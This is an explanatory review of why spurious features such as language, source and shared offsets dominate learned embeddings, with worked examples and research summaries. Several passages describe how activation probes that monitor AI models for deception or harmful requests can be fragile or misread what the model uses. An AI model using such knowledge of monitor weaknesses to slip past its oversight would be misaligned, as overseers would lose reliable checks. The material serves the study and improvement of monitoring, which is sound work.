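# Spurious features that dominate learned embeddings in AI monitoring and retrieval

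## How embeddings are compared and when a feature is spurious

An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a trained model computes to represent an input such as a sentence, document or image. Embeddings let a computer compare inputs by meaning, so two texts about the same event should have vectors that are close together, even if one text is in German and the other in French. But closeness often reflects another property, such as language. For example, two German texts about different events may be closer together than a German and a French text about the same event. Search engines, clustering tools and automated monitors that use these vectors then sort their inputs by the wrong property, even though the vectors still contain the information the user wanted.

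Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, describe the usual recipe for text. A model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Successive layers of a neural network transform those vectors, and a last step, often a plain average, reduces them to one vector for the whole text. To compare two texts, the system takes the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives the cosine similarity:

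cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Sorting a collection by its cosine similarity to one item gives that item's nearest neighbours. But the score is a single number, and readers can't tell from it what made two items similar. Opitz and colleagues point out that a high score may reflect shared meaning, a related subject, relevance to a question, or little more than overlapping words.

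### Search, clustering and monitoring

The most familiar use is document search. A dense retriever embeds every document in a collection, embeds the user's query, and ranks the documents by similarity to the query. Many chatbots fetch evidence this way before they answer, so a document that ranks too low never reaches the model.

AI companies also embed conversations with their own systems, because there are too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this. A language model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic or language. Clio then embeds one of these attributes, such as a short topic description, and groups the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k cluster centres. On 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics, Clio recovered the right high-level category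 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Anthropic's staff used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was generating search-engine spam, a pattern they could not have seen in any single conversation.

An analyst may want to search transcripts for something other than topic, such as tone or style of reasoning. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary embeddings give the analyst little control over which property is compared. This is true of plain cosine similarity, which has no setting for comparing texts by tone.

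Monitoring a running language model relies on its activations, the vectors of internal values it computes at a given layer and token. An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that engineers train on activations to detect a property such as deception or a harmful request. In its simplest form, it takes the dot product of each token's activation with a learned weight vector w, averages the results over the text, and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes for cyberattack requests performed comparably to a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It also reports that probes were fragile when the inputs changed in kind, for example from short prompts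 to long ones. Google has deployed such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Spurious for which purpose?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, but machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how machine-learning papers use it and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a human would rely on it, or whether it would do harm. In one of their cases, a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differs between hospitals, and so do rates of pneumonia, so the token helped the model's predictions without showing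 anything about the patient's lungs.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the user's purpose. The token is a distraction for a doctor, but it is the right thing to look at for a clerk who has to sort unlabelled scans by hospital. The target feature is the property by which the user wants items to count as similar. A spurious feature is a property that affects similarity, or a monitor's score, but is irrelevant to the user's purpose.

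Language is the clearest example of a feature that is useful for one task and spurious for another. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) embedded summaries of Swiss court decisions in German and French. The two languages separated almost perfectly along the direction in which the embeddings varied most. This helps an archivist who wants to sort the summaries by language, but it hinders a lawyer who has a German summary and wants its French counterpart. Erasing the language signal made matching across languages far more accurate.

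The same embeddings can serve both purposes. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a vector as a long list of values, mostly zero, many of which match a nameable concept. It identifies the values associated with language in a multilingual model's embeddings, then rebuilds the embeddings once from those values alone and once without them. In two-dimensional maps, the original embeddings cluster by language, and suppressing the language values makes the clusters overlap. Such maps distort distances, so they are only rough evidence, but they suggest that language occupies a part of the embedding that one user can keep and another can discard.

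### Splitting a similarity score into its parts

Fan and colleagues make the problem precise with a simple linear model. They write the embedding x of a document as a sum of four parts:

x = Az + Bc + Du + e

Here z is the content of interest, such as the topic; c contains the recorded spurious features, such as source or language; u contains the unrecorded ones, perhaps the author's style; and e is noise. The matrices A, B and D map these features to directions in the embedding space, and their size determines how strongly each feature shows up there. The variables z, c, u and e have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

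Now take a second document x′, with its own z′, c′, u′ and e′. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity is just the dot product, and multiplying out the two sums gives sixteen terms:

x · x′ = Az · Az′ + Bc · Bc′ + Du · Du′ + e · e′ + (twelve cross terms)

Only the first term, Az · Az′, compares the two documents by content. The cross terms combine different kinds of features, such as the topic of one document and the source of the other. They are zero if these features lie in perpendicular directions. Otherwise, they average to zero over many random pairs of documents but can still raise or lower an individual score.

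The term Bc · Bc′ distorts similarity scores more systematically. When two documents share a source, c equals c′ and the term becomes the squared length of Bc, which can't be negative. Every pair from the same source gets this bonus, whatever the documents are about, and it grows with the square of how strongly the model represents source. The term Du · Du′ gives the same kind of bonus to documents that share an unrecorded feature, which is harder to correct for because the user has no label for it.

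The assumption that the parts are uncorrelated is convenient but often false. Senators tweet about some subjects more than they legislate on them, so knowing that a text is a tweet helps predict its topic. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that when content and source are correlated in this way, removing the source can also alter the content.

### A worked example

Suppose a collection contains bills and tweets, each about either immigration or health care. A model represents each item as the vector (3s, t), where the source s is +1 for a bill and −1 for a tweet, and the topic t is +1 for immigration and −1 for health care. All four combinations are equally common, so source and topic are independent. A bill about immigration has the vector (3, 1), and a tweet about immigration has the vector (−3, 1).

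The first coordinate is always 3 or −3, so its variance is 9. The second is always 1 or −1, with variance 1. Source therefore has a variance share of 9/10, where variance share means the fraction of the total variance of a set of embeddings that one feature's value accounts for. (Measuring it in real embeddings, where features don't come with their own coordinates, takes more work.) Every vector has length √10, so the cosine similarity of two items is

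(9ss′ + tt′) / 10 = 0.9ss′ + 0.1tt′

The weights in this formula are the variance shares themselves. Compared with the bill about immigration, the four kinds of item score as follows:

| Item | Vector | Cosine similarity to (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bill about immigration | (3, 1) | 1.0 |
| Bill about health care | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| Tweet about immigration | (−3, 1) | −0.8 |
| Tweet about health care | (−3, −1) | −1.0 |

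If the collection has 1,000 items, 250 of each of the four kinds, a user who searches with this bill for tweets on the same subject will find all 500 bills ranked ahead of the first tweet. Recall@10, the share of queries whose correct item appears among the first ten results, is zero for such searches. Clustering has the same problem, since k-means with two clusters splits the collection into bills and tweets rather than by subject.

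Source dominates in this example, meaning that its share of the variance is large enough to decide which items are nearest neighbours. It doesn't need a 90% share to do this. If source has share p and topic has the rest, a bill on the other topic scores 2p − 1 and a tweet on the same topic scores 1 − 2p, so the bill ranks above the tweet whenever p is greater than one half. At 51% the scores are nearly tied, but the ranking is just as bad as at 90%. Real embeddings contain many features and some noise, which make the change in ranking more gradual.

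The embeddings still contain all the information about the topic. A linear classifier with weights (0, 1) ignores the first coordinate and uses t to label every item correctly. We can choose a classifier's weights, but cosine similarity counts each coordinate in proportion to how much it varies.

That freedom helps only if the training data show which weights to choose. Suppose we train the classifier only on bills about immigration, at (3, 1), and tweets about health care, at (−3, −1). Source and topic always match in this data, and the linear classifier that separates the two groups by the widest margin has weights proportional to (3, 1). Given a tweet about immigration, it computes 3 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8 and labels the tweet "health care". It mislabels every tweet about immigration and every bill about health care, despite a perfect score in training. An activation probe can fail in the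 same way, because its score is also a dot product.

### Encoded, dominant, used

An embedding encodes a feature if a classifier can predict the feature from the embedding better than chance. In the example, the topic is encoded but not dominant. In real data, a partial correction can likewise leave a spurious feature encoded but no longer dominant. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) weakened the source and language signals in several collections. Search and clustering improved on average, even though classifiers could still recover those signals. Weakening a spurious feature can therefore be enough to fix a ranking without removing the feature entirely.

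Because a model goes on computing with its activations, we can also ask whether it uses a feature found in them. A model uses a feature if changing the feature inside the model changes the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read. They trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the sentence vectors with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as they did on models whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when the models started from random ones.

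A direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applied this test to small language models that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, but deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. These models had only two layers, and other interventions indicated that the depth signal plays some part in forming that link, so calling it unused would slightly overstate the result. Models can also use information that probes struggle to read.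 *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models trained to count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them.

Monitoring probes can also have this problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, using an SAE to split the model's activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6% of answers but changed the probe's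 score the most. This is one probe on one narrow task, but it means that a probe's score can change a lot while the model's behaviour hardly changes.

A model can also use a feature that isn't dominant. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It was perfectly accurate on both for new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%.

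## Why training gives some features most of the variance

The small network at the end of the last section computed an easy and a hard property equally well, yet gave the easy one about ten times as much variance. It comes from a series of experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). When one feature dominates a real model, it's hard to tell whether training favoured it because it was simple, common or useful. Lampinen and colleagues controlled for usefulness by having each feature determine one output of the network and making the features statistically independent. Nearly all the networks they analysed computed every feature accurately on new inputs, so neither usefulness nor accuracy could explain the differences in variance.

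### An easy feature and a hard one

The first network reads a list of zeros and ones (32 according to the paper's main text, 64 according to its appendix). It has to report two features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of one input, A. The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of the four inputs W, X, Y and Z are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any one of the four changes its value, so a network that uses fewer than four of them can do no better than guess. The other inputs are noise.

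The researchers trained a network with four hidden layers by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network learned the easy feature almost at once. Even before training, a linear classifier could detect that feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, because random weights pass a single input through more or less intact. The hard feature took much longer to learn, but by the end of training the network computed both with perfect accuracy.

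Learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and it grew fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving most.

The imbalance hides the hard feature from anyone who looks at the strongest directions first. Principal components are the directions in which a set of vectors varies, ordered from most variance to least. The network's vectors formed two clusters that matched the easy feature when plotted on the first two components, and the hard feature appeared only on the third. Each additional easy feature in the task moved the hard one back by one component. When the researchers discarded all but the first two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

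The network still uses the weak direction. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between vectors with and without a feature, then added or subtracted it inside the network. This flipped the network's answers for that feature without changing its answers for the other one. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because the vectors for its two values were closer together.

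### Complexity, learning order and prevalence

Networks also learn easy features first, so either complexity or learning order could explain the result. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, and only then added the easy one. The gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance than the hard one.

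The rest of the gap is related to the number of ways a network can compute a hard feature. For example, a network can compute a simpler feature, "exactly one of X and Y is 1", as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the intermediate values differ. A network that mixes several such routes spreads the hard feature over many directions, and measuring only the variance due to the final answer misses most of them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore counted the variance due to every combination of the four relevant inputs. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. Spreading a feature over many directions makes similarity search worse, because two items can share the feature's value and still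 have quite different vectors.

How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it takes up. In another experiment, the networks learned two easy and two hard features. One feature of each difficulty appeared in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features took up less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, even though the networks computed all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features in effect receive more training updates, so networks learn them earlier.

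Part of this gap probably comes from how often each feature occurs. A feature that is present in a fraction q of the items and shifts the vector by a fixed amount Δ contributes q(1 − q)|Δ|² to the variance. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 for a feature present in half the items and 0.09 for one present in a tenth, so the rarer feature would contribute about a third as much even if both shifted the vector by the same distance. A feature's share of the variance therefore depends on the mix of items in the collection as well as on the model.

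### Output position and number of values

The same paper also tests transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each model read a string of letters and output a series of features, such as whether part of the string matched a given sequence. The experiment varied the order of these features across 128 datasets. In the layer just before the output, features that came early in the series took up more variance than those that came late. The order made little difference in the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input.

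In a more language-like test, transformers read English sentences from a small artificial grammar and output several facts about each. Near the output, noun identity, which can take many values, accounted for the most variance, and whether a noun was singular or plural accounted for much less. Sentiment, which had three values, also accounted for more variance than tense, which had two. In the encoder, however, sentence structure dominated. The layer chosen for an activation probe can therefore change which feature is strongest in the probe's training data.

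These imbalances also carried over to classifiers. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the vectors from their first type of network, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both were weak predictors, but relied heavily on the easy one when both were strong. The classifier in the bills and tweets example relied on source in much the same way.

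### Where the pattern reverses

Simple features often get the most variance, but not always. In one experiment, image networks were trained to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. In ordinary convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, colour had the most variance. In ResNets, which add connections that let information skip layers, shape had the most, although colour dominated briefly early in training.

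Lampinen and colleagues suspect that skip connections favour features that a network has to piece together from a large area, but adding them to their first type of network did not produce the same shift. ResNets also went back to favouring colour and texture when the task had only two labels per feature and the image contained two irrelevant objects, so even incidental details of the task can change which feature dominates.

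The second exception involves dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When Lampinen and colleagues combined moderate dropout with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, their simple networks gave slightly more variance to the hard feature, but only at the very end of training. Earlier, the easy feature still dominated, even though the networks already did well on the hard one. Transformers trained with dropout on the sequence tasks still showed their usual biases. The researchers expect large models to resemble the earlier stage, because developers don't usually train them to full convergence, but they did not test this.

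### What variance hides from an analyst

Lampinen and colleagues returned to these networks in *Representation biases* (2025) to ask how far researchers can understand a system by analysing its internal vectors. Many methods of analysis treat variance as a sign of importance. One, representational similarity analysis, compares two systems by checking whether they agree on which inputs are similar. By this measure, a network trained on both the easy and the hard task was very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. Likewise, two embedding models that agree on which documents are neighbours may share little beyond the simplest features.

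Using a different similarity measure doesn't obviously solve this, since the researchers found much the same distortion with cosine distance. Ignoring variance would give noise the same weight as everything else, and most directions in a network's last layer are noise. In the network with two outputs, for example, at most two directions can affect the answers.

Experiments that change the network's internal values give stronger evidence, but researchers tend to use the same variance-driven methods to choose what to change, so they may never test a weak feature. SAEs could also miss weak features. Lampinen and colleagues noted in 2024 that an SAE learns by minimising the squared error of its reconstruction, which favours high-variance features.

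As an extreme case, the 2025 paper describes homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built this way would use information that no simple probe could read. It would be too slow for many practical uses, and nobody suggests that language models work like this, but the example rules out any general guarantee that important features are easy to find. The paper still argues that analysing representations is worthwhile. The dominant features in its networks did affect the output, but so did other features.

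### What contrastive training asks of an embedding

The networks above had a separate output for each feature, so they had to learn every feature. Contrastive training doesn't specify which features to learn. It pulls the embeddings of matched pairs together and pushes those of other pairs apart. A matched pair might be a question and its answer, a sentence and its translation, or two crops of the same photograph.

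The usual training objective is the InfoNCE loss. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, give it in a form that, for an item i with partner j, amounts to

loss(i) = −log [ exp(cos(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(i, k)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every other item k in the batch (the group of examples the model processes together), including the partner j. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction can be read as the probability that the model picks the right partner out of the batch. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

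Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. Any feature that makes the partner more similar to i than the rest of the batch will lower the loss. Suppose there are 256 candidates and τ is 0.05. A model that finds all candidates equally similar has a loss of log 256, or about 5.5. Now suppose it picks up a single feature that only the partner shares with i, which raises the partner's cosine similarity to 1 and leaves the others at 0.5. The loss becomes

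log(1 + 255 × exp(−0.5/0.05)) ≈ 0.01

The feature could be the text's topic or a serial number that appears in both halves of the pair. Either way, the model now gives the right partner a probability of about 99%, and the gradient that increases the partner's similarity has fallen to roughly 1% of its initial strength. A second feature can add little to that probability, even if it would be useful to a later user.

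### Why sources end up apart

A feature can reduce the loss by narrowing down the candidates, even if it doesn't identify the exact partner. Suppose half of the batch is bills and half is tweets, and both members of every matched pair come from the same source. A model that detects only the source can rule out half of the candidates, which lowers the loss from log 256 to log 128, or from about 5.5 to 4.9. With ten equally common sources, the saving would be log 10, or about 2.3. Source is usually easy to detect from vocabulary and format, so the model can easily reduce its loss by moving the embeddings of different sources apart.

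Developers can remove this incentive by filling each batch from a single source, since source then no longer helps to find the partner. But this doesn't bring the sources together. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a source part and a content part in perpendicular directions, each with half of the squared length. If c is the cosine similarity of two content parts, two items from the same source have a similarity of

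0.5 + 0.5c

In a single-source batch, every candidate gets the same 0.5 from the source part. This contributes the same factor to the numerator of the InfoNCE fraction and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels out. If the partner's content matches perfectly (c = 1) and the other candidates are unrelated (c = 0), the partner's similarity is 1 and the others' are 0.5, as in the example above, and the loss is again about 0.01.

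Ranking errors appear when a user searches across both sources. If the two source parts point in opposite directions, the similarity of a bill and a tweet is −0.5 + 0.5c, where c is the similarity of their content. When the query is a bill, a tweet with perfectly matching content scores 0, while an unrelated bill scores 0.5. The model therefore ranks unrelated bills above the matching tweet, even though its training loss is almost as low as it can get.

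Single-source batches preserve whatever separation the model had at the start, for example from its earlier training on ordinary text, but they don't create it. There is a slight pressure to reduce the separation, because the source part takes up length that the content part could use, but removing the source part entirely would lower the loss by only about 0.01.

Pairs that cross sources push training much harder to shrink the source part. If the partner of a bill is a tweet and the batch contains both kinds, the same embeddings give the partner a score of 0 and each of the 128 unrelated bills a score of 0.5. The loss is then almost 15, compared with 5.5 when all candidates score the same. The developers' choice of pairs and batches can therefore matter as much as their choice of loss function.

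### Feature suppression

Researchers first documented this problem in image models, where they call it feature suppression. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) defines it as a model using some helpful features and ignoring others. The model often uses the simpler features, such as colour rather than shape.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect by building images with two competing features. In one dataset, they overlaid photographs with handwritten digits and varied how many different digits there were. In another, they placed two digits of different sizes on the same canvas. In a third, they added extra channels to each photograph that contained a random number, identical in both versions of the image. Ideally, a model would learn both features, but a few bits of easy shared information could weaken or prevent learning of the other feature, and large objects crowded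 out small ones. The random number is an experimental version of the serial number in the example above, since it can identify the partner but contains no information about what the photograph shows.

The standard defence is data augmentation, altering the two versions of an image so that an unwanted feature no longer matches. For example, two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so developers shift the colours at random. Chen and colleagues note that without this step the learned embeddings are much worse. To use this defence, developers must know which feature to disrupt and be able to disrupt it without damaging the rest.

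*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* explains why minimising the InfoNCE loss does not always prevent feature suppression, and reports that the choice of matched and unmatched pairs also affects which features a model learns. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) analyses suppression mathematically and connects it to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simpler features first.

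*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reviews the follow-up research. One group found that the temperature affects which features a model learns and which it suppresses. Another found that some augmentations destroy information the model should have kept. A third found that CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space, assigns unreasonably high similarity to some images with different content. *Learning the Unlearned* proposes training in stages, each meant to add new features without losing old ones. It also notes that few other methods address suppression directly.

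Suppressing a feature can be worse than letting another feature dominate it. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the weaker feature was still in the vectors, so a user could in principle find it and give it more weight. But if training has prevented a model from learning a feature at all, adjusting its embeddings later cannot recover it.

### Proofs that the shortcut comes first

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine the order in which networks learn a spurious feature and the feature that determines the label. Both study classifiers rather than contrastive training.

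*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a network with one hidden layer that learns from a fresh batch of examples at each step. Each input has d entries, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal (exclusive or, XOR). The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining entries are noise.

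At the start of training, putting weight on the third entry helps immediately because that entry correlates with the label on its own. Neither of the first two entries correlates with the label by itself, since each is useful only in combination with the other. In the proof, the shortcut and the XOR feature can both grow at a rate proportional to their current size, but the shortcut also gets an early push that is larger by a factor of about √d. The shortcut soon determines nearly all of the network's predictions.

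After that, the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently, and those examples contribute very little to further learning, so the growth of the XOR feature becomes exponentially small. Similarly, in the InfoNCE example, one feature lowered the loss so far that learning another could lower it only slightly more.

As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on those where it doesn't. The training data would have been enough for the network to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut had been absent.

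The proof requires λ, the share of exceptions in the data, to shrink faster than 1/log d. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and a simplified analysis of a single neuron. In the simulations, networks could eventually learn the correct XOR rule when exceptions were common enough, but some neurons still represented the shortcut. In the single-neuron analysis, the XOR feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This is about 0.40 if 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are, so the feature grows less than a quarter as fast when exceptions are a tenth as common.

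Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a simple condition for the shortcut to win early on. If the spurious feature has strength βˢ, the correct feature has strength βᶜ, and the two agree in a fraction α of the examples, the condition is

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

If the spurious and correct features agree in 95% of examples, the spurious one needs to be only about 11% stronger. If they agree in 60%, it has to be more than five times as strong, and at 50% no amount of strength is enough. When the spurious feature is strong enough, the network initially leans, on average, towards the right answer where the two features agree and the wrong one where they conflict.

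This proof doesn't establish how long that period lasts. It also relies on a standard approximation, the neural tangent kernel, which treats a network's output as linear in its weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid that approximation, but their result covers only one artificial task.

Fazla and Hashemi also studied a real network trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water. The network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. For both this network and CLIP, the paper shows pairs of images that had similar embeddings because of their backgrounds, even though the birds looked quite different. These pairs are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens, but they link the theory about classifiers to the nearest-neighbour problem.

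### From toy models to large embedding models

One counterexample is enough to refute a general assumption, so even the toy networks of Lampinen and colleagues show that a feature's share of the variance need not match its role in the computation. Lampinen and colleagues also identify causes worth checking in larger models, such as how common a feature is and how early the model learned it.

Predicting which feature will dominate a particular large model is much harder. The ResNet results reversed after small changes to the task, and a language model handles far more features than any of these networks. Depth may also matter, because the gap between easy and hard features was somewhat larger in deeper networks. The researchers could remove the gap in their simplest networks only because they knew every feature in advance and could retrain from scratch on the hard one, which they don't think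 is feasible for a language model. In the closest evidence they cite from realistic data, Fel and colleagues studied ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that simpler features tended to appear earlier and matter more to the networks' decisions.

The argument from the InfoNCE loss follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the size of the model. But it shows only which embeddings would achieve a low loss. A model can achieve one by separating inputs by source, or by ignoring source and representing content in detail. Which of these training produces depends on the starting weights, the choice of pairs and batches, and how quickly the model learns each feature.

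## Directions shared by all embeddings and corrections that need no labels

The linear model in the first section assumed that every feature averages to zero across a collection. Real embeddings usually have a mean well away from zero, so even unrelated items share a large common part and look similar. Computing this mean and the directions in which the embeddings vary most requires no labels. Several popular corrections use these quantities, but without labels they can't distinguish a spurious feature from the target feature.

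### How a shared mean raises every score

Let m be the mean of all the embeddings in a collection. Write two unrelated items as x = m + a and y = m + b, where a and b vary independently and average to zero. Their dot product is

x · y = |m|² + m · b + a · m + a · b

The last three terms average to zero, so the expected dot product is |m|². The expected squared length of either vector is |m|² + V, where V is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. If the lengths don't vary much, dividing the first quantity by the second gives

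expected cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + V)

Suppose an embedding has 768 coordinates, each with variance 1, so the total variance V is 768. One coordinate has a mean of 60 and the rest have a mean of 0, so the squared length of the mean vector, |m|², is 3,600. The expected cosine of two unrelated items is then 3,600/4,368, or about 0.82, and a rule that flags pairs above 0.8 as near-duplicates would flag almost every pair. Subtracting the mean from every vector reduces the expected cosine to 0.

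The offset also narrows the range of scores. Only the term a · b compares the parts specific to each item. Cosine similarity divides this term by about 4,368 instead of 768, which shrinks its effect on the score by a factor of almost six.

The order of the results changes less than the scores do. A coordinate that is large but nearly constant adds about the same amount to every score, so the ranking still depends on the other coordinates. A coordinate that varies a lot can determine the order even if its mean is zero. In the bills and tweets example, the average cosine of two random items is 0, yet source determines the ranking.

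### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

Embeddings are isotropic if they spread evenly in all directions and anisotropic if they don't. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, by averaging the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words. In an isotropic layer the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A similarity of 0.95 between two uses of a word is low if random words average 0.99, so Ethayarajh subtracted the random-word average from other similarity measurements.

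Ethayarajh described the embeddings as occupying a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few coordinates produce this cone. They measured how much each coordinate i contributes to the cosine of two vectors u and v, uᵢvᵢ/(|u||v|), and averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

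Rogue dimensions also had unusually high variance, so they affected how pairs of embeddings ranked by similarity as well as the average similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. But the model's predictions hardly changed when they set that coordinate to zero. The gap between the effect on similarities and the effect on predictions was similar in GPT-2 and smaller in BERT.

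Much of what these coordinates encode has little to do with meaning. Many responded strongly to full stops or to the first token of the input. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for tokens elsewhere. Embeddings also commonly encode word frequency. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) showed that the top two principal components of older word embeddings track how common a word is, and *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports the same for BERT and XLNet, though not for GPT-2. According to a regression in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), each doubling of a word's frequency lowers the cosine between two uses with the same meaning by about 0.01, so a word a thousand times as common would score about 0.1 lower.

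### What newer models still show

Newer embedding models often have a large shared mean too. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, studied 38 models from 15 organisations. Each model's mean vector barely changed with the language or the prompt, which suggests that it comes from the model rather than the texts. In the five models they examined most closely, the mean vector's length ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. Since these embeddings have length 1, |m|² + V equals 1 and the expected cosine is |m|², which ranged from 0.04 to 0.72. Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with large means, so their sample doesn't show how common large means are.

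Rogue dimensions are much rarer in models trained to produce embeddings. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models, the newest from 2024. In this selection, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B are ordinary language models, and contrastive training produced the rest:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
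| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

E5-large embeddings have a higher average cosine than those of Qwen2.5-7B, but no single coordinate dominates them. They share a large offset and otherwise spread out fairly well. The older problem of dominant coordinates mostly affects people who directly compare the internal vectors of an ordinary language model, for example to avoid training a separate embedding model.

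*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two quick checks on such vectors. One is the average cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs. The other is the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length, which is close to 1 if the vectors all point in a similar direction. Both detect a shared offset, but neither would detect the source feature in the bills and tweets example, because its mean is zero.

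### Hubs

Some items are neighbours of very many others, a problem known as hubness. To measure it, researchers count how many queries have an item x among their first k results. This count is the item's k-occurrence, Nₖ(x). *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) follows the usual practice of summarising the counts by their skewness:

skewness = average of [(Nₖ(x) − mean) / standard deviation]³

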